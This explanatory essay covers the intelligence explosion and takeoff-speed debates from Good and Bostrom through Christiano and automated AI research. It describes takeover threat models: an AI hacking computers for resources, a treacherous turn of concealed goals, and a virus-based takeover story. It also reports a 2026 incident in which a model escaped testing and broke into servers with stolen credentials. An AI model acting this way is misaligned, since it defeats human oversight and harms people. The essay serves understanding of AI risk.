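# The Intelligence Explosion and Fast Takeoff in AI Risk, Compared with the Judgment Day Story

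## What an intelligence explosion is, and what happens on Judgment Day

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems would do the research that leads to better AI systems, which would be better still at that research, and advances that used to take years would take months or less. Many arguments that AI could end in disaster assume something like this, because people would then have very little time to notice and correct a dangerous system.

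The idea of an intelligence explosion reminds many people of *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), in which the military computer Skynet learns very quickly, becomes self-aware one night in August 1997 and starts a nuclear war. The hypothesis is almost thirty years older than the film and began as a short argument about machine design.

### The original argument

The worry that machines might take over is older still. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) observed that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Turing concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from 1951, in which Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting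 the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, added the idea of machines that design better machines, which is missing from both remarks. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) states the whole argument in the following three sentences.

- An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
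- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- So such a machine could design machines better than itself.
- The result, "unquestionably", would be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.
- The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Later writers often omit the proviso at the end when they quote the passage. For example, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) leaves it out. That analysis is by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

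The first three steps are hard to fault. If a machine is better than every human engineer at everything engineers do, it is better than the engineers who built it, and it can presumably improve on their work. The fourth step is less secure. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good leaves a premise unstated, namely that the process repeats. The first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. But repetition guarantees only a series of improvements, not their size or pace. Suppose the first round adds one unit of ability, the next adds half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. Nothing in Good's three sentences rules this out, so his premises don't justify the word "unquestionably".

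Good had reasons to expect machine intelligence to rise steeply. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a bad bargain, but thought that if anyone could build one, a machine at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent. An earlier version of the argument, in Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), makes the same point with animals. Good thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger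 and far more economical one. These are guesses about how ability grows with the size of a machine, and Good had no measurements to support them.

The 1962 essay is in some ways the more careful of the two. In a note, Good defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred in any science, and in the text he imagines medicine making giant strides every month. He also allows that there may be a ceiling, in which case machines would be merely "fantastically useful" for searching through information and for other work that needs a large memory and modest intelligence. Good thought there was probably no such ceiling. An editor of the volume was less sure, and commented that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

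Good expected an ultraintelligent machine too early. In 1962 he guessed it would arrive in 1978, and in his 1965 paper he called it more probable than not within the twentieth century. These errors are a reason to distrust his sense of timing, but they do little damage to his argument, which contains no date and is about what would follow if such a machine existed.

### Four claims that people run together

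Someone who says that they believe in an intelligence explosion, or that they don't, may have any of four claims in mind:

1. AI will surpass human ability.
2. AI will improve AI.
3. The improvement will be explosive.
4. The result will be catastrophic.

Good reasoned that a machine that surpasses us can therefore design machines. In practice, AI began to improve AI well before it surpassed people at everything. Ord lists cases in which researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, discover a more efficient way to multiply matrices (which neural networks do an enormous number of times), help write the code of new AI systems, and run experiments on how to improve them.

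Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Ord applies the term whether humans do nearly all of the work or none of it, and whether a system rewrites its own files or builds an entirely new system. The loop may explode, speed progress up by some multiple, or fizzle out. A company that reports recursive self-improvement in its laboratories is therefore telling us that the loop exists, but whether it will lead to an explosion is still open.

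Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software (algorithms, data and training methods), the design of computer chips, or the manufacture of chips. The last two increase compute, the field's word for the computing hardware and running time used to train and run AI systems and test research ideas. A software-driven intelligence explosion would need better algorithms, data and code, but not more or better chips.

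The three loops have very different generation times, meaning the time it takes to go round the loop once. Forethought estimated in 2025 that training a new leading model took about three months, getting a new chip design into factories and printing a stock of chips took many months, and building new factories took years. These delays make an instantaneous explosion unlikely, though they might shrink as AI gets better at the work. The most sudden scenarios are nearly always about software because the software loop has the shortest delay.

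Takeoff is the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff happens too quickly for people and institutions to respond during it, while a gradual takeoff lasts enough years for people to observe, test and adapt. Some writers use "fast" to mean days and others use it to mean many months, so the word is of little use without a time span. People who expect a fast takeoff usually do so because they expect an intelligence explosion.

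Good did not think an intelligence explosion must lead to catastrophe, meaning here human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. One estimate had put the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good valued the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

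The argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to catastrophe needs at least one more premise, usually that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed robots that resent their low status as science fiction. It saw the danger in competition for the scarce resources that people need to survive.

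Ord gives several reasons why the speed of an intelligence explosion could make misalignment harder to survive, though none of them makes an explosion more likely. AI capabilities might outpace safety research and society's ability to understand what is happening. A single misaligned system that builds its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them. Larger jumps between releases would also deprive people of the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

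### What "explosive" means in numbers

In everyday speech, "exponential" just means very fast, but the disputes over an intelligence explosion depend on a finer distinction. The table below illustrates it using a measure of AI ability that starts at 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, then 4, then 8 … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
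| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 |

After one year the three columns look the same, but after five the last column is far ahead. The exponential column has a constant doubling time of one year. The last column doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, and three times in the third.

Even fast exponential growth becomes an intelligence explosion only if the doubling time falls a long way, either in one large drop or repeatedly. Forethought notes that effective training compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware, had recently been doubling about every three months. It puts the theoretical limit at roughly a hundred times that pace, or a doubling every day or so. Nobody knows whether AI research could get anywhere near that limit.

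Growth is more extreme than any in the table if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. The tenth finishes about seventeen hours before the end of the second year, and infinitely many more fit into those hours. The curve goes to infinity at a finite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Futurists have used the word for all sorts of turning points, often with what Ord calls an "almost mystical undertone", but only the mathematical sense is useful here.

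Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some limit would intervene first and the model would stop fitting, though it could still describe much of the growth before then. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. The last column of the table eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite in every year. Which of these curves AI research would follow depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

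### The story in the films

Good thought it curious that people so seldom mentioned the need for a docile machine outside science fiction, and he remarked that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". *The Terminator*, the best-known story about a machine that was not docile, came out nineteen years later, in 1984.

In *The Terminator* (1984), machines in the year 2029 send a cyborg back in time to kill Sarah Connor, whose son will lead the human resistance. Kyle Reese, a soldier who follows the cyborg to protect her, explains where the machines came from. The military had a powerful new network of defence computers, Skynet, which was connected to everything and trusted to run it all. Then, people say, it "got smart". In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug quotes Reese's explanation that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", including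 those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond", choosing extermination. Reese doesn't mention hatred, and skluug reads the motive as self-preservation.

The dates come from the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, which James Cameron directed and, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 2* entry, wrote with William Wisher. This time a reprogrammed Terminator protects Sarah's son John, and it tells Sarah what is coming. The company Cyberdyne Systems has salvaged the processor of the first film's cyborg, and an engineer there, Miles Dyson, is months away from a revolutionary chip based on it. Within three years Cyberdyne will become the largest supplier of military computers. Its machines will fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews, and Congress will pass a bill to fund Skynet.

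Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and humans no longer make the decisions in strategic defence. It begins to learn "at a geometric rate", which, taken literally, corresponds to the exponential column of the table. Twenty-five days later, at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August, it becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug. Skynet fights back by launching missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterstrike will destroy its enemies in the United States. Three billion people die, and the survivors call the war Judgment Day. These events are still in the future during the film, and Sarah, John and the Terminator spend much of it trying to prevent them by destroying Dyson's work.

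The Terminator never explains how a learning machine becomes self-aware. Larry Yaeger, who worked on neural networks at Apple and whom the film-makers asked to check the script's technical content, offers an explanation in *T2 and Technology*. He suggests that Skynet builds up a map of the world, notices that all its data converge on one place and all its decisions come from there, and so puts itself on the map. Yaeger found it almost hard to imagine a truly learning computer that could not do the same. This is speculation, and he presented no experiment to support it.

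People still compare real AI to the film. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *James Cameron tried to warn us*, the Associated Press reporters Kellman and Bahr (2026) described "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for the date, 22 July, but added that the Skynet of the films is not at hand. Such a nickname can make the danger feel closer to some people and sillier to others, but neither reaction is evidence about whether AI research can accelerate itself in the way Good supposed and lead to an intelligence explosion.

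## The case that one AI system could leap ahead within days

Good's argument leaves open how long an intelligence explosion would take and how many machines would take part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued that a single AI system could pull far ahead of everything else on Earth within weeks or even hours, an event he nicknamed "foom". He defended this view in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it more systematically in a 2014 book. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote before today's large language models existed, and they mostly had in mind a program that could understand and rewrite its own code.

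### Why improvement might come in a rush

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest from a bond. Someone who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, while someone who buys more bonds with it earns compound interest. Engineers who improve computers are like the person who spends the interest, because better computers don't improve the engineers' own brains. An AI that improves its own methods of thinking is like the person who reinvests, because each improvement can help it make the next. Yudkowsky expected this loop either to stall quickly, because one improvement failed to lead to another, or to accelerate rapidly. He thought smooth progress at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

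One reader of the post objected that compound interest can run at any rate, so the equation has no natural dividing line between slow and fast. Another, who signed as Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff of six months after saying he couldn't calculate its path. Yudkowsky answered that, of all the speeds at which a machine might improve itself, very few are close to the speed at which people deliberate. That answer is reasonable if we know nothing else about the speed. But as Phil replied, people do all the work on an AI at the beginning and build the parts it runs on, so its early progress depends on their pace. Yudkowsky's point applies better to the period after the machine has taken over most of the work.

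Yudkowsky's other mechanisms are meant to explain how an AI that improves itself slowly could suddenly speed up. Suppose a moderately able AI runs on a thousand processors and calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then rents computers or breaks into poorly defended ones across the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also run on all the extra machines, so it would do more to bring about the next one. Yudkowsky compares this to a pile of uranium, in which the same reaction dies out or sustains itself depending on how much uranium there is.

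A late insight could have a similar effect. The processors of 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky suspected that computers were already fast enough for high-grade thinking and that researchers didn't know how to program them for it. If so, whoever found the missing idea would immediately have a machine that thought much faster than people do. Bostrom calls this unused capacity a hardware overhang. The comparison is weaker than it looks because billions of neurons work at the same time. Yudkowsky thought this parallelism mostly makes up for the slowness of each neuron, but he offered no measurement. He expected the main jump in capability to come when an AI could do AI theory as well as the people who write the textbooks.

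Bostrom also describes an overhang of unread text. He imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed, and that masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. In *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The same objection applies to hardware, since a project that could gain a lot from cheap extra computers would presumably have bought them already. Grace was right about the reading. Language models are trained on much of the public internet, so the leap Bostrom describes can no longer come from a machine reading all that text for the first time.

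### The step from ape to human

Yudkowsky used biology to argue that small changes in a mind can have very large effects. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have broadly similar anatomy. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet only humans have built cities. Four chimpanzees have about as much brain as one person, but together they can't do one person's thinking. Yudkowsky concluded that there may be a threshold at which a few last adjustments turn a passable general intelligence into an extremely powerful one. He called this only a light suggestion. Our common ancestor with chimpanzees lived several million years ago, which is long enough for many ordinary adaptations to add up.

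In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restates the case in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind becomes when it uses its thinking to improve minds. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. One such observation is the growth of the hominid brain. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection keeps adding it only while the benefit outweighs the energy used, and in our ancestors it kept adding tissue for a very long time. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the benefit of a bigger brain was rising, presumably because better wiring made the extra tissue more useful. He warns against using the same facts to work out how much intelligence a given amount of brain produces.

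This is decent evidence that evolution did not hit a barrier just below human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about speed, because the process took millions of years. Yudkowsky answers that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

Greater intelligence also doesn't necessarily bring much greater power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. His review of Bostrom's book appears in *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's posts. Human history partly supports his objection. People with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without farms or metal tools, and most of our power over other animals came later, from knowledge that generations accumulated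 and passed on.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, puts the question of speed into one expression:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort a given improvement requires. Nobody has units for either quantity, and Bostrom calls the expression qualitative. It is still useful because it separates two routes to a fast takeoff: each improvement may require less effort, or the total effort may grow.

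The effort can come from the system itself, the people who run the project and the rest of the world. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. He illustrates what happens next with a simple model.

Suppose outside researchers supply a steady 100 units of effort, and this doubles a system's ability every eighteen months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software together. Steady effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as ability rises, so that a system twice as able is half as hard to improve by a given amount. At the crossover, the system supplies 100 units of its own, so total effort is 200 units and ability grows at twice the original percentage rate. Once ability has doubled, the system supplies 200 units, total effort is 300, and ability grows at three times the original rate.

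| System's own effort | Total effort | Months since crossover | Months the last doubling took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 18 |
| 200 | 300 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 500 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| 800 | 900 | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,600 | 1,700 | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| 3,200 | 3,300 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| 6,400 | 6,500 | 17.6 | 0.4 |

The outside researchers put in as much effort in the last row as in the first, but by then it adds little to the system's progress. The curve reaches a singularity at the end of the eighteenth month. Less than a day earlier, the system becomes a thousand times as able as it was at the crossover. Bostrom expects physical limits to intervene before the singularity.

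Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He measures from when a machine matches an ordinary adult to when it vastly exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. By this definition his illustration is a moderate takeoff, even if we count only from the crossover, though the final sixteenfold gain before the thousandfold mark takes less than twelve days. For the whole takeoff to fit into days, he needs a further assumption, such as a large overhang or doublings that take seconds because everything happens at electronic speed. He thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one, but did not rule it out.

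The result depends heavily on what one assumes about recalcitrance. If it stays constant after the crossover, the singularity disappears and growth is exponential. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, instead assumes that recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. A system a thousand times as able then faces improvements about a thousand times as hard, so the two cancel and ability grows linearly. Benthall's claim that Bostrom overlooks this possibility isn't quite fair, because Bostrom discusses how easy improvements run out and argues that a takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance rose moderately. But Benthall's calculation shows that a steeper rise could prevent a fast takeoff.

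Benthall also doubts that a machine could get much better by thinking alone. Part of intelligence is prediction, and a predictor can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy can only rise until it is perfect, and hardware limits speed. A machine can find better starting assumptions only by learning from data, which must come from the outside world. This is a stronger argument against a machine becoming all-powerful in a sealed room than against rapid improvement by one that has a network connection and is far from the limits. Yudkowsky had already conceded that limits exist, but argued that they make no difference to a takeoff if they are far above the human brain's abilities.

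### From a lead to a catastrophe

A very fast takeoff would be alarming in anybody's hands, but the argument for catastrophe also depends on how far one project could get ahead of its rivals. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. To judge how large a lead one AI project might have, he measured how long the second superpower took to catch up with the first in six military and space technologies of the twentieth century. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb 49 months after the United States. The gap was one month for human spaceflight and about five years for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

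If these lags are typical, the leader in a takeoff lasting days will finish before the runner-up starts, while in one lasting decades several projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom imagines a less obvious case in between, a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. The crossover comes after nine months and superintelligence three months later. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months from the crossover. A lead that would be unremarkable in ordinary industry becomes overwhelming because the fastest growth comes at the end. Ord makes the same point about recursive self-improvement today, which could widen the gap in ability between a leading system and one a few months behind it.

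A takeoff of hours or days would leave people no time to learn from a failure. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it go wrong and correcting it, but here there would be no second version to correct. Our fate would depend on the precautions already in place. Bostrom writes that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". At best, someone might carry out a simple action planned in advance, which he likens to opening the briefcase that holds the nuclear launch codes.

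That would be tolerable if the system's goals were good, but developers can only test a system at the level of power it has during the tests. Suppose an AI's final goal is to please its sponsor. While it is weak, the best way to do that may be to do useful work. Once it is strong enough, it may be able to satisfy the goal more completely by making the sponsor mindlessly happy. The goal would be the same, but nobody would have seen what it led to when the system had more options.

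Developers who tested for the problem might not find it. An AI that has worked out such a plan, and knows that people would object, has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops pretending a treacherous turn. This part of the argument does not depend on a takeoff within days, since a system could conceal its aims for years. But a sudden takeoff makes the problem worse by leaving less time to discover the deception.

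### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that machines would probably eventually surpass people at nearly all mental work, but he objected to the idea that one project, with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could improve faster than everyone else put together. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Hanson's alternative as something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and each invention gives others something to build on.

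*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) begins with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself, repeat the cycle until its costs are lower than anyone else's, and then suddenly expand to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

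Hanson then offered a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He was remarkably right about computers, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. This looks like a good opportunity for self-improving tools to carry a small group far ahead of the rest of the economy, if they ever could. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools need more than a few key insights. They also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

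Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better text editor saves an engineer some time, but the engineer still does the hard thinking with the same brain. He and Hanson agreed on a list of conditions that help one competitor pull away from the others, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and few leaks of information. Yudkowsky wanted to add "recursivity", the speed with which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work.

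Grace, who was sceptical of a fast takeoff, illustrates the difference with a calculation in her notes on Bostrom. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. If the same 10% applied to everything the staff did, their work would speed up by close to 10%. Engelbart's tools were closer to the search engine, while an AI that does all of its own research would be closer to the second case.

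Yudkowsky also denied that progress naturally requires a crowd of contributors. He argued that we use large numbers of people to solve large problems because we cannot build one enormous person. One mind that had read every paper in a field could connect their contents directly, whereas a thousand scientists who had each read some of them would have to do so by talking to one another.

Hanson was not persuaded that AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. He later made the same point against Bostrom, arguing that if better software helps to write better software, it should do so outside the project as well as inside it, and that a project that hides its innovations gives up the income from selling them. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval picture of industry in which a single blacksmith forges the whole thing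 and brandishes it in the town square.

I find the exchange hard to score as a clean win for either man.

Hanson expected a broadly capable system to need thousands of well-made modules, and thought software might take centuries to rival people. Language models have advanced faster than he forecast, and they gained their abilities across many subjects from a single broad method of training. But large companies built them using a great deal of hardware and many ideas that outsiders had published, rather than one program improving itself by rewriting its own code.

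In her assessment of Bostrom's chapter, Grace accepted that a promising AI would attract more effort, but pointed out that this happens to promising projects all the time. A project that attracts more effort is still a long way from contributing more to its own progress than the whole outside world does, and Bostrom does not estimate where that crossover lies. Without that estimate, the case for a leap by a single system explains how it could happen but not how likely it is.

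### The sudden leap in Yudkowsky's later work

Yudkowsky has since changed part of his view. He once thought that rapid gains would require recursive self-improvement, but he has acknowledged that AI abilities instead grew a great deal through scaling, meaning larger models and more computing power. He also came to think it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels below superintelligence before any intelligence explosion began.

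In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's core claim is that if people build superhuman AI, the default outcome is that they lose control of it. The claim applies whether AI takes a weekend or a decade to become superhuman.

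The book does include a takeover story, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts. A superintelligent AI releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, because people will then turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they are not predicting these particular events. They want to show that the most intelligent party has many ways to win, including some that no human has thought of. The story depends on how far the AI's abilities exceed ours, and it would still work if the AI had acquired them gradually. But slower progress would give people more chances to discover the AI's aims before it was strong enough to act on them.

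## The case that automated AI research would compress years into months

Most people who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2025 and 2026 expected AI companies to automate more and more of their own research, making progress extremely fast but still continuous. They did not expect one program to leap ahead overnight. Their view built on *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who led work on alignment at OpenAI.

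### What Christiano meant by "slow"

Christiano reasoned that a weaker version of a technology usually comes first. Before anyone builds AI that can double world output in a year, someone will build AI that can raise it by about half in a year, and he expected years to pass between the two. From this he derived a test, quoted in full by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical precedents for AI. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

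"Slow" is a misleading word for this. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, nearly twice China's rate in its fastest decades. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: eight years, then four, two and one. This easily passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, yet the one-year doubling starts only two years after the four-year doubling ends. Bostrom might well call it a moderate takeoff.

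Christiano cared about the difference because it affects what the world would be like when superhuman AI arrives. He imagined that weaker AI systems would already have caused upheaval by then, while the people he disagreed with imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The test can mislead because it measures the economy, which may lag behind AI. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which AI can replace people at any work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1% as much as people, so total output grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years. That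 is just short of a doubling, so AI growth at a constant rate fails the test for a slow takeoff. Ordinary growth of 3% a year in human output would reverse this result, but if AI output quadrupled every year, the takeoff would count as fast even with that growth.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky replied with a related complaint that progress can look gradual in hindsight, when you know which quantity to plot, even if it didn't look gradual to the people living through it.

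Christiano now expects rapid progress. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development down. If superintelligence arrived on that schedule and soon doubled world output in a year, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by his own test, because world output hasn't come close to doubling in any recent four-year period.

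### A workforce that improves itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most prominent statement of the continuous view. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate their own research and development (R&D). The author list shows how widely the concern has spread, but the argument still has to be judged on its merits. The paper reviews existing evidence and proposes policies but reports no new experiments.

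In the loop they describe, AI systems that are good at research enlarge the research workforce, because a company can run many copies, and each copy may be faster or better than a person. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Similar loops have existed before. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think this loop is different because a design tool helps an engineer with only part of the job, while AI that replaces researchers at one task after another speeds up a growing share of the whole process.

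Automated AI research could compress years of progress into months without a sudden insight. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes how early coding assistants speed up AI research a little, intermediate systems speed it up more, and nearly human-level systems do the vast majority of the work and speed it up many times. The early stages take slightly less time than past progress would suggest, and the late stages take much less.

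Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the computers it already has. Such companies now employ thousands. The calculation is short:

- Language models produce text in tokens, fragments that average a little less than a word. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion of them a day.
- On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues take this as one researcher's working day.
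- Ten trillion divided by 500,000 is 20 million researchers. An error of ten times in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computing power to run as today's models. That may be optimistic, since models often do better on hard problems by generating more text. It also assumes the use of all of OpenAI's capacity, though the company needs some of it to serve customers. But going by the central figure, a tenth of that capacity could still run two million AI researchers. Even after large deductions, the automated researchers would far outnumber the human staff, and this is the strongest part of the argument.

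It is harder to say how much faster the research would go. Chan and colleagues suggest that if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That is plausible, but a tenfold increase might not speed progress up by as much. A kitchen that loses nine of its ten cooks will serve far fewer meals, but hiring ninety more may not increase its output tenfold if it still has the same stove.

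The automated workforce would also keep growing on the same hardware. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. Some of that drop came from better hardware, but a substantial part came from software. If software alone could sustain those rates, the same computers would support a hundred times as many AI researchers within eight months to a little over two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

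To estimate a timetable, Chan and colleagues assume that AI has taken over all AI research and that the efficiency of its software at first doubles every four and a half months, roughly the recent rate. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. That percentage comes from uncertain estimates of r, the returns to research effort, which measures whether growth in research labour outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The second doubling takes about three and a half months and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so advances that would take a year at today's pace take about five weeks.

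Taken literally, the curve reaches a singularity less than two months later. Chan and colleagues reject that part of the model because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited.

### Why software comes before chips and factories

The paper concentrates on software partly because the software loop has the shortest delays. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought analysis of the three feedback loops, also estimated how likely each loop is to accelerate and how far it could go. The table gives their March 2025 estimates, which they call very rough.

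| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop would accelerate by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model; less for later fine-tuning | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip technology | All research at chip designers and manufacturers | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | A million times |
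| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have direct access to their own data and working methods. Chip research is more varied, needs physical experiments, and depends on knowledge that specialists outside the AI companies pass on to their apprentices. Chip production would need advanced robots.

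The trillionfold figure for software combines two estimates. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guess that the first AI as able as a top human will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs to learn. Matching the efficiency of the human brain would close that gap, and they think a further improvement of about ten millionfold might be possible, though this second estimate is close to guesswork. If capabilities continue to track effective compute as they have recently, the combined gain would be worth about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models.

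The loops can also work together. Forethought put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined and about 90% for all three, leaving aside regulation, war and other human obstacles. Doubting that software could do it alone therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software and chip research are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, and progress begins at about its 2020–2024 pace. It accelerates only as robots build more factories, and eventually doubles within months or less. In another, software progress accelerates, then stalls after a gain of about a thousand times, and slower growth from hardware follows.

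The route would affect who gains power as well as how much warning people get. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think a software-driven explosion would probably begin in the United States and favour the owners of AI chips and algorithms. An explosion that needed factories would spread power more widely and might give a larger role to countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

### Four sources of friction

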